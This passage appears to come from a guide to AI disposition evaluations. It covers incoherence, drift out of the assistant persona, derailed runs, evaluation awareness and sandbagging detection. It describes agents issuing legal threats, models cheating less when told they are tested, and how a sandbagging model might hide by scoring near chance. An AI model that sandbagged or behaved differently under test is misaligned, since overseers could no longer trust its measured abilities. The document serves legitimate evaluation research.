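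An agent's aim can also rest on a false belief, as when the vending-machine agent wrote to the FBI to stop what it mistook for theft. Evaluators should replay the session with the belief corrected before they draw conclusions about the aim. If the agent then returns to selling snacks, the letter is better evidence of confusion than of a disposition to accuse people.

### Systematic error and incoherence

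Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure how far a model's errors are systematic. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, they divide the error over repeated attempts at the same task into two parts. Bias is the error that remains in the average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. If y is the model's answer and t the correct one, then

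average of (y − t)² = (average of y − t)² + variance of y

The first term on the right is the squared bias. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 24. A model that always answers 48 has a squared bias of 576, no variance and an incoherence of 0. A model that answers 12 half the time and 36 the other half is right on average, so its incoherence is 1. A thrashing model that submitted 24 in half of its attempts and 48 in the rest would average 36. Its squared bias and variance would both be 144, giving an incoherence of 0.5.

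The researchers applied versions of this measure to multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety questions. The longer models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This held even among attempts at the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't fully explain it. But a model may reason longer because it is already uncertain, in which case the extra reasoning would be a symptom of that uncertainty. Larger models were more coherent in some settings and less coherent in others.

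These results suggest that a strange act late in a long run is more likely to be incoherent than part of a stable plan. The act could still be harmful, and the measure alone can't identify an aim. A model that has memorised a wrong answer errs consistently without pursuing any aim. Conversely, an agent might pursue one hidden aim by a different route each time. Its actions would look incoherent even though the outcome was always the same, so evaluators should measure outcomes as well as actions.

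### When a model leaves its assistant character

Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant, but they can also write as many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to measure how closely a model keeps to the assistant role. They had three open models (Gemma 2, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3) play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity. This activity varied mainly along one direction, from characters resembling the assistant, such as a consultant, to fantastical ones, such as a ghost. If v is a vector of length 1 along this direction and h is the model's current internal activity, the dot product h·v gives the model's position along it.

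The researchers then followed this position through long simulated conversations. The models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted the position well, so the content of a conversation evidently matters as well as its length.

As the models moved away from the assistant end, they became more likely to give harmful answers, and some supported a simulated user's delusions. When the researchers kept the activity within its normal range along this direction, harmful answers to prompts designed to draw the model into another character roughly halved, while scores on standard tests hardly changed. This intervention is better evidence than the drift alone that moving away from the assistant end contributes to harmful answers.

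In a disposition evaluation, the same question can therefore get a different answer after a hundred messages than at the start. Neither answer alone is the model's true disposition. The early answer is a better guide to short, ordinary conversations, while the later one shows what a user might see after a long, emotional exchange. An evaluator who reports only one should state which conditions it applies to.

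Loss of the assistant character probably doesn't explain most breakdowns in coding agents, since coding kept these models close to the assistant end. It is a more plausible explanation when an agent has spent hundreds of messages lamenting the failure of its business.

### How derailed runs distort the rate

Many disposition evaluations include a tempting opportunity, such as a chance to cheat or hide a mistake. If the model goes off task before reaching it, the run provides no information about what the model would have done.

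Suppose an evaluator carries out 1,000 runs. In 250 of them, the agent derails before the choice arises. In the remaining 750, it misbehaves 24 times. The rate of misbehaviour is 2.4% of all runs but 3.2% of the runs that reached the choice. In general, with m cases of misbehaviour, n runs and d early derailments,

rate among all runs = m / n

rate among runs that faced the choice = m / (n − d)

The lower figure comes from counting each derailed run as one in which the agent behaved well. This can reverse a comparison between models. A second model that misbehaved in 2.8% of its runs and never derailed would look worse than the first model, at 2.4%, although it misbehaved less often when it had the choice. The first model's score could also improve if it derailed more often.

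The 95% confidence interval for the 3.2% figure runs from about 2.2% to 4.7%. As with capability scores, the runs that derailed may also have differed from the rest. If the agents in those runs would have misbehaved twice as often as the others had they not derailed, there would have been 16 more cases, and the rate for all 1,000 runs would have been 4.0%.

Placing the choice earlier reduces the number of lost runs. If the risk of derailing is the same at every message and 25% of runs derail before a choice at message 200, only about 7% would derail before a choice at message 50. But the evaluation would then measure behaviour in a shorter context. Runs that derail after the choice should stay in the calculation, because the agent has already chosen.

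### When a breakdown looks like malice

The opposite error is to count a breakdown as deliberate misconduct. Derailed runs can contain accusations, threats and refusals, and a scanner that looks for these will flag them whatever their cause. It would have flagged the vending-machine agent's legal threats against its supplier, although the threats began when the agent misread a delivery.

Suppose the scanner in the previous example labels 25 of the 250 derailed runs as malicious. Together with the 24 real cases, it would flag 49 runs, or 4.9% of the total. The reported rate would be about 1.5 times the correct 3.2%, and 25 of the 49 flagged runs would never have reached the choice.

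Evaluators can avoid this by recording harm and purpose separately. A threatening email can harm its recipient whether or not the agent was confused, so it belongs in any count of harmful acts. Before concluding that the agent is disposed to threaten people, the evaluator should have evidence that the behavior recurs when the agent understands its situation. Planning and attempts to avoid detection would strengthen that conclusion. Fluent writing would add little, because agents can write clear emails about events that never happened.

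### Sudden remarks that this is a test

An agent may suddenly remark that it is probably in a test. The remark is often correct, so evaluators shouldn't assume that the model is confused, even if the remark looks like a digression.

Internal awareness of being tested is now common in Anthropic's models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for it in transcripts of automated safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model rated each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures include transcripts where the model never mentioned a test.

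In a post, cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about how, or how much, the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. That awareness could make a model more careful, or it could lead the model to treat a harmful act as part of a game.

One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. Over a couple of days in November 2026, peralice tested Anthropic's models in an environment that tempted them to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative and come from one environment. They also show how the model behaves when told it is being tested, which may differ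 from how it behaves when it only suspects a test.

Anthropic directly reduced Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested by suppressing internal representations of it. Suppressing one of these representations moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated safety tests, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. In three staged scenarios, including one about blackmail, misbehaviour stayed near zero. However, the method left a fair amount of unspoken awareness, so these tests may have understated how much awareness affects behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness much more often than earlier models, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

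Evaluators can test whether the model has recognized the evaluation or is confused by varying the clues that reveal the test. If the remarks become rarer when the scenario is more realistic, the model is probably responding to those clues. If they appear just as often in ordinary use, a habit learned in training or a contaminated context is more likely. Evaluators also need to check whether the agent carries on with its task after the remark. If it does, the run belongs in the results, marked so that readers can compare runs with and without the remark.

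### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail on purpose, for example to hide a dangerous ability. This is called sandbagging. The model could do this by giving up, losing track of the task or writing nonsense, so sandbagging could look just like a collapse in a single transcript.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations of Opus 4.6 and earlier snapshots from its training. Another Claude model graded each transcript, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging. Even with a perfect grader, zero cases in 1,000 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Anthropic also acknowledges that this method could easily miss a model that underperforms without writing down its intention.

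A second check compared scores from different stages of training, because a model that started to hide an ability during training should score lower on the relevant tasks. Anthropic found a clear fall on 8 of about 200 tasks. It attributed three of the falls to refusals, since a version trained without safeguards still scored highly on those tasks. Every version did well on another two tasks, and one fall came from a quirk that had no effect in longer contexts. Anthropic had no clear explanation for the last two, which were on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics, although a brief investigation suggested harmless variation.

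Suppressing Opus 4.6's representations of being tested, or those linked to refusal, made no significant difference to its scores on two sets of biology questions. If the model had held back because it recognised a test, its scores should have risen. In the July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic also reported that it found no sandbagging in its monitoring.

The most useful evidence would be selective failure. An agent that has collapsed should also do badly on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, while a sandbagging agent might fail only where success would reveal something dangerous. Replays could show whether the failure depends on what the model believes about the consequences. For example, the evaluator could replay the session with and without a sentence that says a high score will lead to restrictions. If the agent fails much more often with the sentence, confusion is an unlikely explanation.

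Scores below chance are another warning sign. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, random guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, and 10 or fewer only about once in 7,000 tests. A model that scores this low probably has some information about the right answers and is avoiding them, unless the wrong options are unusually misleading. A model that was careful to hide deliberate underperformance would aim for a more ordinary score, so a score at or above chance is only weak evidence that the model isn't underperforming on purpose.
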